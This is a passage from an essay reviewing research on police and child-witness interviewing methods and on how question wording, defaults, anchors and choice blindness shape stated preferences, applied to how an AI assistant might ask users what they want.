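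The original protocol did little for children who were afraid to speak, and interviewers using a later revision are meant to be more supportive. They are meant to be warm whatever the child says, and to praise effort rather than the content of an answer. In Garven's experiments, by contrast, interviewers praised children for saying "yes".

### Recording, checking and supervision

Rules about questions are hard to enforce if nobody else hears the questions. A traditional witness statement is a continuous account, usually written by the officer, so a detail the officer suggested can look as if the witness volunteered it. A recording preserves the question along with the answer. It also spares the interviewer much of the note-taking, so he can listen.

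The recording has to cover the whole interview, since a tape of the confession alone would leave out whatever produced it. Schollum reports that the camera angle strongly influences whether jurors think a confession was voluntary, and APT recommends keeping both people in the frame because showing only the interviewee distorts viewers' judgement. Officers who have recording equipment but do not use it should write down why.

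When the only record of an interview is written, the Méndez Principles call for the interviewer to go through it with the interviewee, note any amendments and invite him to sign it. This gives him a second chance to correct the account, but it works less well against suggestion, because someone who has come to believe a suggested detail won't know to correct it. If there is an audio or video recording, a reviewer can still find the question that introduced the detail.

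Lamb and colleagues compared four ways of training interviewers and found that short, intensive courses generally left them little better than before. The only interviewers who made lasting improvements were those who used the structured protocol and kept attending workshops, where they reviewed recordings of their recent interviews. In the six months after close supervision and detailed feedback ended, interviewers in a related study asked fewer open questions and turned to focused ones sooner. Open questioning therefore seems to be a habit that interviewers lose without practice. England and Wales adopted a five-level training structure in 2003, with one level for supervisors and another for advisers who help to plan major or complex interviews.

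### Witnesses and suspects

PEACE covers both witnesses and suspects, but interviewers use different techniques within it. The United Nations assigns free recall and the cognitive interview to witnesses and victims, and conversation management to suspects. Schollum instead divides the techniques by how cooperative the person is, with free recall for anyone who cooperates, including suspects, and conversation management for anyone who resists. This seems the better distinction, because some suspects want to explain themselves and some witnesses are protecting a friend.

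In conversation management, the suspect first gives his own version of events. The police then raise the topics they need to cover, and challenge him only after that. With a willing witness, this kind of free account mainly helps memory, but with a suspect it also commits him to a version that the police can compare with evidence he has not yet seen. The interviewer may then reveal that evidence a piece at a time. Such tactics make sense when someone may be hiding the truth, but they have little place with people who are trying to help, as users of AI assistants usually are.

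Suspects also have legal protections that witnesses don't need in the same way, including a warning about how the police may use their answers, the right to silence and access to a lawyer. Officers could avoid providing these protections by calling a suspect a witness. The Méndez Principles therefore require an interviewer who begins to suspect a witness to stop the interview, tell the witness that their status has changed and give them time to use their new rights.

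### The spread of the reforms, and the case for accusation

The Méndez Principles are named after Juan Méndez, who called for international standards on interviewing in 2016, when he was the UN's Special Rapporteur on Torture. A committee of 15 experts worked on them for four years, consulted more than 80 others from over 40 countries, and adopted them in May 2021. They apply to intelligence and military interviewers as well as the police. They contain much of what PEACE does, though they don't prescribe a particular model: an uninterrupted account, open questions, a search for alternative explanations and a full recording. The United Nations manual, which followed in February 2024, adopts PEACE openly but splits the account stage into a free account and a later step for clarifying and disclosing evidence. UN police officers are to use it in their own investigations and when they advise national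 forces.

The United States has been slower to change. In *Science-based Interviewing to Improve Investigative Outcomes*, Severino reports that investigators from over 17 American agencies described little or no formal training in interviewing. Where training exists, it often draws on the Reid technique, in which an investigator accuses a suspect and tries to make confessing easier. The investigator may play down the offence by suggesting that anyone would have lost their temper. Other accusatory interrogators exaggerate the evidence or warn that silence will make things worse.

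A guilty person has good reason not to volunteer the truth, so defenders of accusatory interrogation argue that "Tell me what happened" will produce a denial or a lie. They also argue that many crimes leave too little physical evidence to convict anyone without a confession. Severino, a retired Los Angeles detective who criticizes the tactics, concedes that they do elicit statements, and American courts have generally supported their use. Defenders add that a properly trained investigator interviews first and accuses only people he has good reason to think guilty, so an innocent person should rarely face the pressure.

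This last argument depends on investigators being able to tell who is guilty, often from how a suspect behaves. But the Méndez Principles state that body language and emotional reactions are unreliable signs of lying, even for trained investigators. An investigator who mistakes an innocent man's nervousness for guilt will then pressure him, and is likely to interpret whatever he says as further evidence of guilt.

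The tactics can also make confessions less informative, even when they increase the number of confessions. Suppose police question 80 guilty and 20 innocent people. Without pressure, 40 of the guilty and one of the innocent confess, so about 2% of the confessions are false. With pressure, 50 of the guilty and five of the innocent confess. The police get ten more true confessions, but about 9% of the confessions are now false, and nothing in a confession reliably shows whether it is true.

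It is also unclear whether pressure changes many minds. In the research that Schollum reviewed, most suspects who confessed did so early in the interview, few changed their story after denying the offence, and by far the most important reason for confessing was that the evidence looked strong. This fits the approach of gathering evidence first, though defenders of pressure could still say that those interviewers had not pressed hard enough.

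Severino describes a Los Angeles case in which confrontational interviews about a 2012 murder yielded little. Two years later, detectives with new training avoided accusations and got the same suspect talking, and inconsistencies in his account helped to convict him. One success chosen by an advocate is weak evidence, especially since the suspect might have been more willing to talk after two years anyway. A fairer comparison may come from Indianapolis, where the research institute RTI has a grant to design what would be the first randomised field trial of the newer methods in the United States. The trial would compare detectives trained in the newer methods with colleagues using their usual ones, in units that investigate homicide, aggravated assault and robbery.

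## Did the reforms improve what interviewers learn?

In studies of real police interviews, including the trial planned in Indianapolis, researchers can count the details a witness gives but can seldom check which are true, because there is usually no film of the crime.

An interviewing method can increase how much people say without increasing the share of it that is true, or the reverse. Suppose one witness gives 10 details, all correct, and another gives 50, of which 45 are correct. The second witness has given 35 more correct details, but also five false ones. A detective looking for leads would probably prefer the second witness, since he can check the details and drop those that prove false, but a court with no other evidence might prefer the first.

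Many evaluations score whether interviewers followed the recommended method, which is easy to do from a transcript, but measure neither outcome. If researchers define a good interview as one with many open questions, and trained officers then conduct better interviews, this shows only that the training changed what officers do. Researchers need other evidence to show that the new behaviour helps officers get closer to the truth.

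### What PEACE changed

Interviewing before the reforms left a lot of room for improvement. Schollum's review for New Zealand Police describes a 1987 study of American officers with about ten years' service and no standard training in interviewing. They typically began by asking the witness what had happened, then interrupted the answer after an average of 7.5 seconds. The average interview contained three open questions and 26 short-answer questions.

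In the first evaluation of PEACE, in 1993, officers knew more and interviewed better after the one-week course, and they had kept the improvement six months later. *National evaluation of the PEACE Investigative Interviewing Course* (Clarke and Milne, 2001) assessed interviewing in ordinary police work after the course was introduced, using recordings of 177 interviews with suspects and 75 with witnesses from six forces in England and Wales.

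The suspect interviews were adequate. Officers generally met the legal requirements and kept to the point, though they were poor at summarising and at challenging what suspects said. The witness interviews were much worse, according to the figures in Schollum's review. Only 38% of interviewers made a real attempt to get the witness's own account, and 62% never asked whether the witness wanted to add or change anything. The assessors judged that 29% of interviewers obtained a comprehensive account, 62% a partial one and 9% a brief one. We can learn little about accuracy from these ratings, because someone listening to a tape can notice that the officer forgot to ask about the getaway car but can't tell whether the witness described it correctly. Few earlier evaluations had included witnesses, so it is hard to tell from these figures whether PEACE had improved witness interviews.

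Comparisons of trained and untrained officers come closer to answering this question, and most have found modest changes. *The PEACE Model of Investigative Interviewing* (Barron, 2017) compared 52 suspect interviews from one Canadian force.

| | Untrained officers (27 interviews) | PEACE-trained officers (25 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, as a share of everything the interviewer said | 0.7% | 2.1% |
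| Leading questions | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Closed yes-or-no questions | 12.6% | 11.8% |
| Average number of words the suspect spoke | 3,011 | 5,441 |
| Suspects who confessed | 59% | 48% |

Trained officers asked less than half as many leading questions as untrained officers, but about as many yes-or-no questions, and open questions remained very rare. Suspects said much more to trained officers, but the amounts varied so widely that the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and a suspect who is lying can also talk at length. The difference in confessions was not significant, but with so few interviews Barron could not rule out that the training reduces confessions. Nobody knows how many of the lost confessions would have been true, so it is unclear whether having fewer would be worse. The interviews by untrained officers also took place earlier, from 2005 to 2009,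 so other changes in the force may explain some of the differences.

A Canadian study of witness interviews by MacDonald and colleagues found clearer improvements. *Evaluating the Vermont State police's PEACE model training program* (Fallon, Snook and colleagues, 2021) reports that trained officers did better by 1.65 standard deviations at opening the interview, but by only 0.54 at drawing out the account, which gives police most of the information they seek. *The cognitive interview* (Milne, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) cites what seems to be the same study as an example of training that did not carry over into practice. Both descriptions could be fair if the officers improved but still fell well short.

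Fallon and colleagues tested what officers in Vermont had learned from PEACE courses. On a 30-question test, average scores rose from 67% to 79% among 72 trainee officers and road troopers who took a three-day course, and from 77% to 85% among 46 detectives who took a two-week one. After the courses, about a third of the first group and a quarter of the detectives still could not pick out an open-ended question. This first phase of a longer evaluation did not look at any interviews, but the researchers planned to compare transcripts from trained and untrained officers later. Without that comparison, the higher scores are weak evidence of better interviewing, because interviewers in other studies often learned the principles and went on interviewing much as before.

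### The NICHD Protocol in real investigations

The NICHD Protocol has more field evidence, much of it collected by the protocol's developers. In studies from four countries that Lamb and colleagues review, interviewers who used the protocol asked at least three times as many open questions as they did without it, and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones. In real investigations generally, a single open prompt drew three to five times as much information as a more focused one. A 2015 meta-analysis by Benia and colleagues, which Pérez-Cano and colleagues summarise, also found that interviewers trained in the protocol use more invitations, and that children reply to these with more of the details central to the event.

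Lamb and colleagues infer that the extra information was also more likely to be accurate, mainly because open questions had produced more accurate answers in experiments. In real interviews, researchers have to use indirect measures of accuracy, such as whether a child contradicts himself. A contradiction shows that at least one of the child's statements is wrong, but he may also be wrong every time without contradicting himself.

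Berg, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2019) reviewed this evidence for the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, which considered it unclear whether open questions led to more truthful accounts, although they seemed to be accepted as best practice. In *The accuracy of using open-ended questions in structured conversations with children*, they found only seven field studies, covering 239 children aged 3 to 16 in England, Israel, Sweden and the United States, all suspected victims of sexual abuse. That is a small sample for a rule that so many guidelines treat as settled. Berg and colleagues concluded that open questions seem to yield more credible information than focused ones, but that firm conclusions would need more research.

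Court outcomes are another proxy for whether an account is true. The National Institute of Justice's *Toward a Better Way to Interview Child Victims of Sexual Abuse* (2011) describes 1,280 cases that 11 detectives in Salt Lake County, Utah, investigated either before or after learning the protocol. Prosecutors took on 36% of the earlier cases and 43% of the later ones. Of the few that went to trial, 7 of 13 earlier cases and 16 of 17 later ones ended in conviction. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, classes the protocol as "Promising" because of the rise in charges.

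The National Institute of Justice acknowledges that these results do not show that the children's accounts became more accurate. A fuller account is more useful to a prosecutor and may be more persuasive to a jury, whether or not it is true. The share of accepted cases that ended with the charges dismissed also rose slightly after the change, from 8% to 11%, although the numbers are small.

### When researchers know what happened

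Researchers can measure both outcomes by staging an event, as Pérez-Cano and colleagues did with 60 children aged six or seven and 63 aged eleven or twelve. Each child spent 15 minutes with an adult, playing three of 14 possible games, such as dressing up or hangman. About two weeks later, one of 12 postgraduate students interviewed the child. Six of the students had learned the NICHD Protocol, and the other six had learned the Memorandum of Good Practice, the Home Office's 1992 guidance for interviewing child witnesses in England and Wales. Both tell interviewers to begin with open questions and narrow down gradually, but the NICHD Protocol gives more structure and more examples of what to say. Research assistants then checked every detail the children reported against film of the play sessions.

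The younger children gave an average of 43 details in NICHD interviews and 24 in Memorandum interviews. The older ones averaged 64 and 34. The types of question interviewers asked accounted for the gap, which was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for how many of each type they had asked. NICHD interviewers also asked more questions in total, but that did not account for the gap.

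| Type of question | Average number of details per question | Share of details that were correct (range across the four groups of children) |
|---|---|---|
| Cued invitation | 4.96 | 94–97% |
| Invitation | 3.47 | 87–99% |
| Directive question | 2.87 | 92–95% |
| Option-posing question | 0.94 | 89–93% |

A cued invitation drew about five times as many details as an option-posing question, but the share of correct details did not differ significantly between any of the question types. Cued invitations also drew more wrong details, because they drew more details overall. With the younger children in NICHD interviews, about one detail in twenty was wrong for both types: cued invitations produced an average of 20.1 correct details and 1.0 wrong ones, while option-posing questions produced 2.1 and 0.1.

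The type of question may still affect accuracy. The children got nearly everything right, which left little room for one type to do better than another (a ceiling effect). Accurate answers were also easier to give because the event was recent and pleasant, the interviewers had told the children that they could say "I don't know", and none of them was of preschool age. None of the interviews contained a suggestive question, so the study cannot show how such questions would have affected accuracy.

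The figures for details per question have a different weakness, which favours open prompts. Both groups of interviewers were told to save option-posing questions until open ones had stopped working. By then the child had already reported whatever came easily, so any type of question would have drawn out less. A yes-or-no question also asks for only one detail, so an average of 0.94 is about what one would expect. If interviewers had asked the types in random order, the ratio would probably have been lower than five to one. The order should also have made option-posing questions look less accurate, since the details still missing were presumably those the child remembered least well. Option-posing questions were still about as accurate as the rest, which counts in their favour.

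According to Pérez-Cano and colleagues, only one earlier study, by Brown and colleagues in 2013, had tested the NICHD Protocol with a staged event. Brown and colleagues interviewed 128 children aged five to seven, after a longer delay of four to six weeks. Invitations and cued invitations again drew more details than directive questions. The accuracy results are less clear, because Pérez-Cano and colleagues describe them in two ways. They write in their introduction that errors were more likely in response to directive questions, but in their discussion that invitations and cued invitations slightly increased the probability of errors. Both could be true if the first statement is about the share of answers that were wrong and the second is about the total number of errors, which would match the pattern in their own data.

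In experiments, the cognitive interview also elicits much more correct information, with slightly more error. Fallon and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which it raised the number of correct details people recalled by over 0.87 standard deviations compared with a control interview. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a cognitive interview recalled more correct details than about 81% of the control group. Incorrect details rose by less than 0.28 standard deviations.

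For suspects, the closest equivalent is an experiment in which the researchers know who is guilty. Barron cites a 2011 meta-analysis of such experiments by Meissner and colleagues. Accusatory and information-gathering interviews both led to a large share of true confessions, but information-gathering interviews led to far fewer false ones. A 2014 version that Fallon and colleagues cite found that information-gathering interviews also led to more true confessions. These experiments are better evidence against accusatory interrogation than any of the field comparisons, although someone who confesses in an experiment has much less to lose than a murder suspect.

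### Why trained interviewers go back to closed questions

In the study by Pérez-Cano and colleagues, about 44% of the students' questions in Memorandum interviews and 31% in NICHD interviews were option-posing, even though the students had just finished extensive training and received supervision and feedback throughout. Working interviewers often do worse. In an earlier British study, practitioners trained on the Memorandum used open prompts for only 6% of what they said. *Forensic interviews with preschool children* (2020) covers 207 interviews by specially trained Norwegian police officers, who asked few open questions and many suggestive ones, especially when the youngest children disclosed nothing.

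When a small child doesn't answer an open question, an interviewer may ask a closed one because it will usually get at least a "yes" or a "no". Pérez-Cano and colleagues suspect that their own instructions also contributed. They had given the interviewers a list of topics to cover and told them to use more focused questions if open ones did not produce the essential details. Interviewers with such a list will tend to ask about topics the child hasn't mentioned.

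Police officers are also short of time. *Improvements to the training and professional development of Police in investigative interviewing*, a case study of Milne's work written for the Research Excellence Framework, Britain's assessment of university research, reports that officers found the cognitive interview too cumbersome for some of their work, which ranges from roadside questions to full recorded interviews. Milne and colleagues also blame the training. Many of the original PEACE trainers were poorly prepared, and the programme didn't provide for supervision of witness interviews. A 2011 study found that even officers with advanced training dominated the conversation, and some asked narrow, probing questions of witnesses who were willing to talk. The researchers thought an intensive course on interviewing suspects had overshadowed the three days these officers had spent on the cognitive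 interview. Officers later began to specialise in interviewing either suspects or witnesses, with equivalent training for each.

Interviewers also lose the habit of asking open questions once supervision ends, but they may not need comments on every interview to keep it up. When Lamb and colleagues compared training methods, interviewers who received detailed feedback on each of their interviews did no better than those who only attended the monthly group meetings. By 2007, Israel had made regular group meetings like these compulsory for its interviewers of children.

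### How much harm does a neutral closed question do?

The experiments by Loftus and by Garven and colleagues leave little doubt that leading questions and pressure can produce false reports. The evidence that neutrally worded closed questions also make answers less accurate is weaker than the usual warnings in guidelines suggest.

The evidence is strongest for young children. Lamb and colleagues cite a series of experiments in which yes-or-no and forced-choice questions led to more errors than open ones, with the greatest risk for children aged six and under. The results are less clear for older children and adults. Pérez-Cano and colleagues found no significant difference, and the rise in false reports after Loftus's plain question about the school bus could have been due to chance. Some summaries also make neutral questions look worse than they may be. Lamb and colleagues often report option-posing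 and suggestive questions together, so any errors caused by the suggestive questions are also attributed to the option-posing ones.

Closed questions may still produce more errors than open prompts. Someone answering an open prompt can leave out whatever he is unsure of, while someone facing a closed question must either guess or admit that he doesn't know. If this is the main reason for the extra errors, making "I don't know" an easy answer should prevent many of them. A neutral closed question can also recover a detail that the witness left out as unimportant, so it is better to save such questions for the end of an interview than to ban them.

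If the same is true of preferences, the son planning the birthday may answer "Lunch or dinner?" truthfully, and the main problem with opening with that question is that the assistant will learn little from it.

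## How much do stated preferences depend on how people are asked?

Researchers can check a child's account of a game against a film of it, but they have no such record of a preference. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982), a review of survey experiments, points out that factual questions have true answers that another source could in principle confirm, while opinion questions don't. Researchers who study opinions therefore give comparable groups two versions of a question and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the wording mattered, but the comparison doesn't show which version came closer to what people really think.

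Answers may differ because people report the same preference in different ways, because the question changed what they want, or because of noise. For example, someone with no view might answer the same question differently tomorrow. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the human ratings that developers use to train AI models, lists four signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits with their related attitudes. Few experiments check for all four.

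### Asking with and without a list

In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job. Some people answered in their own words, and others got a card listing five things to choose from. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.1% of those with the card chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, while only 21.3% of those without it gave the nearest equivalent, stimulating work. Chances for advancement fell from 17.2% with the card to 1.8% without it. Nearly 60% of the answers people gave in their own words, such as pleasant work or good conditions, matched nothing on the card, yet only about 1% of those with the card gave an answer that wasn't on it.

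The first list may have been poor, so Schuman and Presser wrote another based on answers people had given in their own words. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and differences remained for the items that both versions shared.

Another of their questions was about the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. According to *Other Problems with Polls*, 61.5% of respondents chose "To think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6% gave that answer when they weren't given a list.

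These gaps probably reflect changed answers more than changed preferences. A parent who says "honesty" may value independent thought just as much but leave it out because it didn't come to mind or seemed too obvious to mention. A list can also clarify a vague answer, since someone who wants "a job I enjoy" may mean one that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open question.

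But people don't seem to find open questions too hard. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer, 1988) found that almost everyone answered them, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested rather than unable. A later experiment, *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991), concluded that open answers, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. Open questions are therefore a good way to find out what is on someone's mind, while lists are better for finding out how they compare particular things. A list becomes a problem when it omits what someone cares about, because they will usually choose something else without complaint.

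### Answers from people with no opinion

Some people will give an opinion on almost anything. When Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30% took a side. Offering "no opinion" as an answer cut this to 10% or less. George Bishop and his colleagues got similar results with a law they had invented, the Public Affairs Act. Nobody could have had a view of that law before being asked, though some people may have guessed what it was about and answered on that basis.

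Asking first whether people have an opinion typically raises the share who say they don't know by 20 to 25 percentage points. But in most of Schuman and Presser's experiments, the balance of opinion among those who did answer barely changed. This is reassuring for pollsters, who care about the overall result, but less so for an assistant, which has only one user's answer and cannot average out the noise.

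Acquiescence has a larger effect on the overall result. Schuman and Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked others whether they agreed with the reverse. In the first group 59.6% agreed, but in the second only 43.2% disagreed. These shares would be equal if wording made no difference, so roughly one person in six would apparently have agreed with either statement.

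The range of answers offered can also act as a hint. Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When the scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours. When it started at "up to two and a half hours", 37.5% did. People seem to have treated the middle of the scale as normal, much as Loftus's interviewees seem to have done with her examples of how many headache products others might have tried.

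Even people's answers about facts such as their income can depend on how they are asked. In an experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, interviewers asked families by telephone whether their income was above each of a series of amounts. When the amounts started at $5,000 and went up, 37.5% of families reported an income of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% when the amounts started at $25,000 and went down.

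The order of the options matters much less. People reading a list slightly favour the first item, and in four experiments with spoken lists the first item gained about two percentage points. Shuffling an assistant's options would therefore remove only a small bias.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The best-known evidence that people form preferences while answering comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked students to choose between pairs of bets such as this one:

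- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. On average it pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average it pays 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should want at least as much money for it as for the long shot. The results for 173 students and six pairs of bets were very different from that.

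| | Put a higher price on the safe bet | Put a higher price on the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time when they had chosen the safe bet and 94% of the time when they had chosen the long shot, so their choices revealed very little about which bet they would price higher.

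The students seem to have cared which bet they got, rather than choosing at random. When they rated the strength of each preference, 65% of them never called one "slight", and the preferences they later reversed were just as strong as the others. In a second experiment, the students' choices depended on how much they could lose, while their prices depended on how much they could win. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point.

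The reversals became less common with real money and careful instructions, but did not disappear. Fourteen students played the bets after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. When they had chosen the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot about 56% of the time. They made the opposite reversal about 11% of the time. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern in Las Vegas. One student they interviewed had chosen the safer bet all three times, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the other bet at 500, 650 and 550.

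These reversals are too systematic to be only noise. But the students may not have had a fixed ranking of the bets before they had to choose or name a price, so the reversals don't show that a question changed an existing preference. Asking that student again in the same way would not have revealed the problem, because the student gave much the same answers every time.

*Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgements can also reverse completely from one task to another. Other reversals have proved less reliable. In 1993, Eldar Shafir found that people could pick the same option both when asked which to choose and when asked which to reject, because they looked for good points when choosing and bad points when rejecting. When other researchers repeated eight of his problems with 1,026 people, two gave similar results, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect. Shafir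 and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that some features people had once seen as good now seemed bad, or the reverse. This is plausible, but it means anyone predicting the effect must first know how people feel about each feature.

### Defaults, recommendations and arbitrary numbers

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79% agreed when they had to choose without a default. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 default studies in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, although the effect varied widely.

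A default can affect what people choose without changing their preferences, because someone who has no view or doesn't want to decide may leave it alone. People may also take a default as a recommendation, and the meta-analysis found larger effects when they were likely to do so. The label "(Recommended)" makes that advice explicit, but the user still has to choose an option, so the figure of 0.68 may not apply to the label.

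Arbitrary numbers can affect preferences too. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) had business students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, say whether they would pay it for various goods, and then state the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet their prices made sense relative to each other. For example, almost everyone offered more for the better of two wines. The students knew which goods they liked more, but seem to have had little idea what each was worth to them in dollars.

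Later experiments have often found much weaker effects. A 2021 meta-analysis of studies on buying and selling prices found an average correlation of about 0.28 between the arbitrary number and the price. This would explain only about 8% of the variation in prices, so a random number doesn't usually determine what people will pay. An assistant that asks "Would you spend more than $2,000?" before the user has mentioned a budget may still influence the answer, especially since the user has reason to think the figure isn't random.

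### Defending a choice one did not make

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for one they rejected, then ask them to explain their choice. In the original experiment, described in the textbook chapter *Thinking and Intelligence*, 120 students looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. The students noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately, and often gave reasons for preferring the woman they had turned down.

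Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether such swaps affect later choices. They had 40 people choose between faces and then choose again from the same pairs. Without a swap, people chose the same face 93.3% of the time. After a swap, they did so 56.6% of the time, or 43.8% when they hadn't noticed the swap. The 43.8% figure may overstate the effect, because people who don't notice a swap may have had weaker preferences to begin with. The 56.6% figure avoids this problem because it includes the swaps people noticed.

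People also spent longer looking at the face they had wrongly received, which might have made them like it more. In a second experiment, people who were openly given a rejected face to look at for ten seconds repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for people who received a rejected face through a hidden swap. The difference was only just significant, but it suggests that falsely believing they had chosen the face mattered too.

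The effect can extend to political opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly moved some of people's answers on a tablet to the other side of the scale. People corrected only about half of these changes. When they rated the issues again, their views had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift lasted at least a week. The shift was considerably larger among people the experimenter had asked to argue for the false answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. By contrast, in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found that the effect on preferences for faces had disappeared after a week.

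Studies of voting intentions have given conflicting results. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' questionnaire answers before the 2010 Swedish election so that the voters appeared to favour the opposing coalition. Voters corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted the false overall score. The researchers concluded that 48% were open to switching sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment. Only 10% switched sides, while another 19% went from a clear intention to undecided.

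Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran similar experiments before a polarised election in Argentina. People again missed many of the altered answers, but none of the 56 who took part in person switched candidates. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5% of those who saw altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that was not significant. People were less confident about altered answers, even those they didn't correct, so they may have sensed that something was wrong.

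A recent experiment casts doubt on whether people are blind to the swaps. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. People mentioned 56.4% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pictures had been swapped, people picked out most of the rest, bringing the total to 92.1%. Their pupils had widened at swaps they didn't mention, which suggests surprise. Ten people never mentioned a swap at the time, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

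If this is what usually happens, many people in choice-blindness experiments are going along with the experimenter rather than mistaking the other option for their own choice. This is a good objection to the claim that people don't know what they chose, but it doesn't undermine the evidence that their attitudes later shift, because someone who knowingly defends a position may still be persuaded by their own arguments. The swaps in Grassi and colleagues' experiment may also have been easier to notice than swaps made with a skilled card trick, since the pictures stayed on screen for five seconds and there were eight of them.

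It is also unclear whether an ordinary choice, without any trick, makes people like what they chose more. For decades, psychologists had people rate several things, choose between two of them and rate them all again, and the chosen item's rating usually rose. But the choice may only reveal a preference that the first rating measured poorly. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled studies that avoid this problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences. *Does choice change preferences* reports a large preregistered experiment with real money that found no such effect for lotteries. Any effect may therefore depend on what people are choosing, and is probably weaker for money than for faces or holidays.

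### When asking changes what people do

The question-behaviour effect is a change in what people do after someone asks them about it. In Steven Sherman's original 1980 study, 31% of people who had first predicted whether they would do something socially desirable later reported doing it, compared with 4% of those who had made no prediction. For socially undesirable behaviour, the figures were 40% and 68%.

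Later studies have found much smaller effects. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) combined 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations, with smaller effects in the better-controlled studies. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who answered a question would score higher than about 56% of those who didn't. Other meta-analyses found effects of 0.09 for health behaviour and 0.24 and 0.28 for wider sets of behaviour. Two large trials, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation, found no effect. The true average is probably nearer the bottom of this range, because researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

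These studies measure what people do, so the questions changed more than people's answers. But a question can change behaviour without changing a preference, for example by reminding someone to get a vaccination they already wanted. In some studies, questions made people with favourable attitudes more likely to act and people with unfavourable attitudes less likely to, which fits this explanation. But Wood, Conner and Miles (2016), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, found little support in 116 tests for any of the main explanations, including this one. They also found larger effects when people predicted what they would do than when they stated what they intended to do.

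### Which preferences resist wording

How people are asked seems to matter somewhat less when the subject is familiar. When Bishop and his colleagues asked people whether they had an opinion before asking what it was, the share saying they had none rose only slightly for a very familiar topic and much more than usual for an unfamiliar one. But the direction of the questions changed the incomes people reported, even though people know roughly what they earn. Familiarity probably helps more when someone has already worked out an answer than when they have to estimate one on the spot.

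Experience with a particular kind of choice may help more. The economist John List (2003) gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles at random and let them swap it for the other. If people's preferences hadn't depended on which one they received, about half should have swapped. About 45% of the dealers did, but only about 23% of the ordinary visitors. The dealers may have differed from the visitors in other ways, and the gamblers in Las Vegas still reversed their preferences.

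The evidence is mixed on whether people are harder to influence about matters important to them. In Sweden, voters who changed their intentions started out less committed to one side than those who didn't, and about half of the voters who resisted mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before. In Argentina, people were more likely to notice an altered answer if they felt strongly about the issue. But Swedish voters who called themselves politically engaged, or certain of their views, were no better at noticing altered answers. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, teenagers immediately noticed about 11% of swaps when the choice was relevant to them and about 10% when it wasn't. Whether people say a subject matters to them is therefore a poor guide to how easily a question will influence them.

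The son planning the birthday may have strong feelings about his mother and still have no firm preference about the venue. He has seen her at enough parties to know whether she enjoys them, so he would probably give much the same answer to that question however an assistant asked it. But he has probably never had to choose between a rooftop and a garden for her, so the wording of that question could well determine his answer.

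## If preferences form during the conversation, what counts as eliciting them faithfully?

The main objection to questioning users the way police question witnesses is that a user may not have a preference yet. A witness's account of a car accident either matches what happened or doesn't, even if nobody filmed it, so a police interviewer who adds nothing of his own at least doesn't make the account less accurate. But if the son planning his mother's birthday has never thought about the venue, he has no earlier wish that an assistant could distort by mentioning rooftops.

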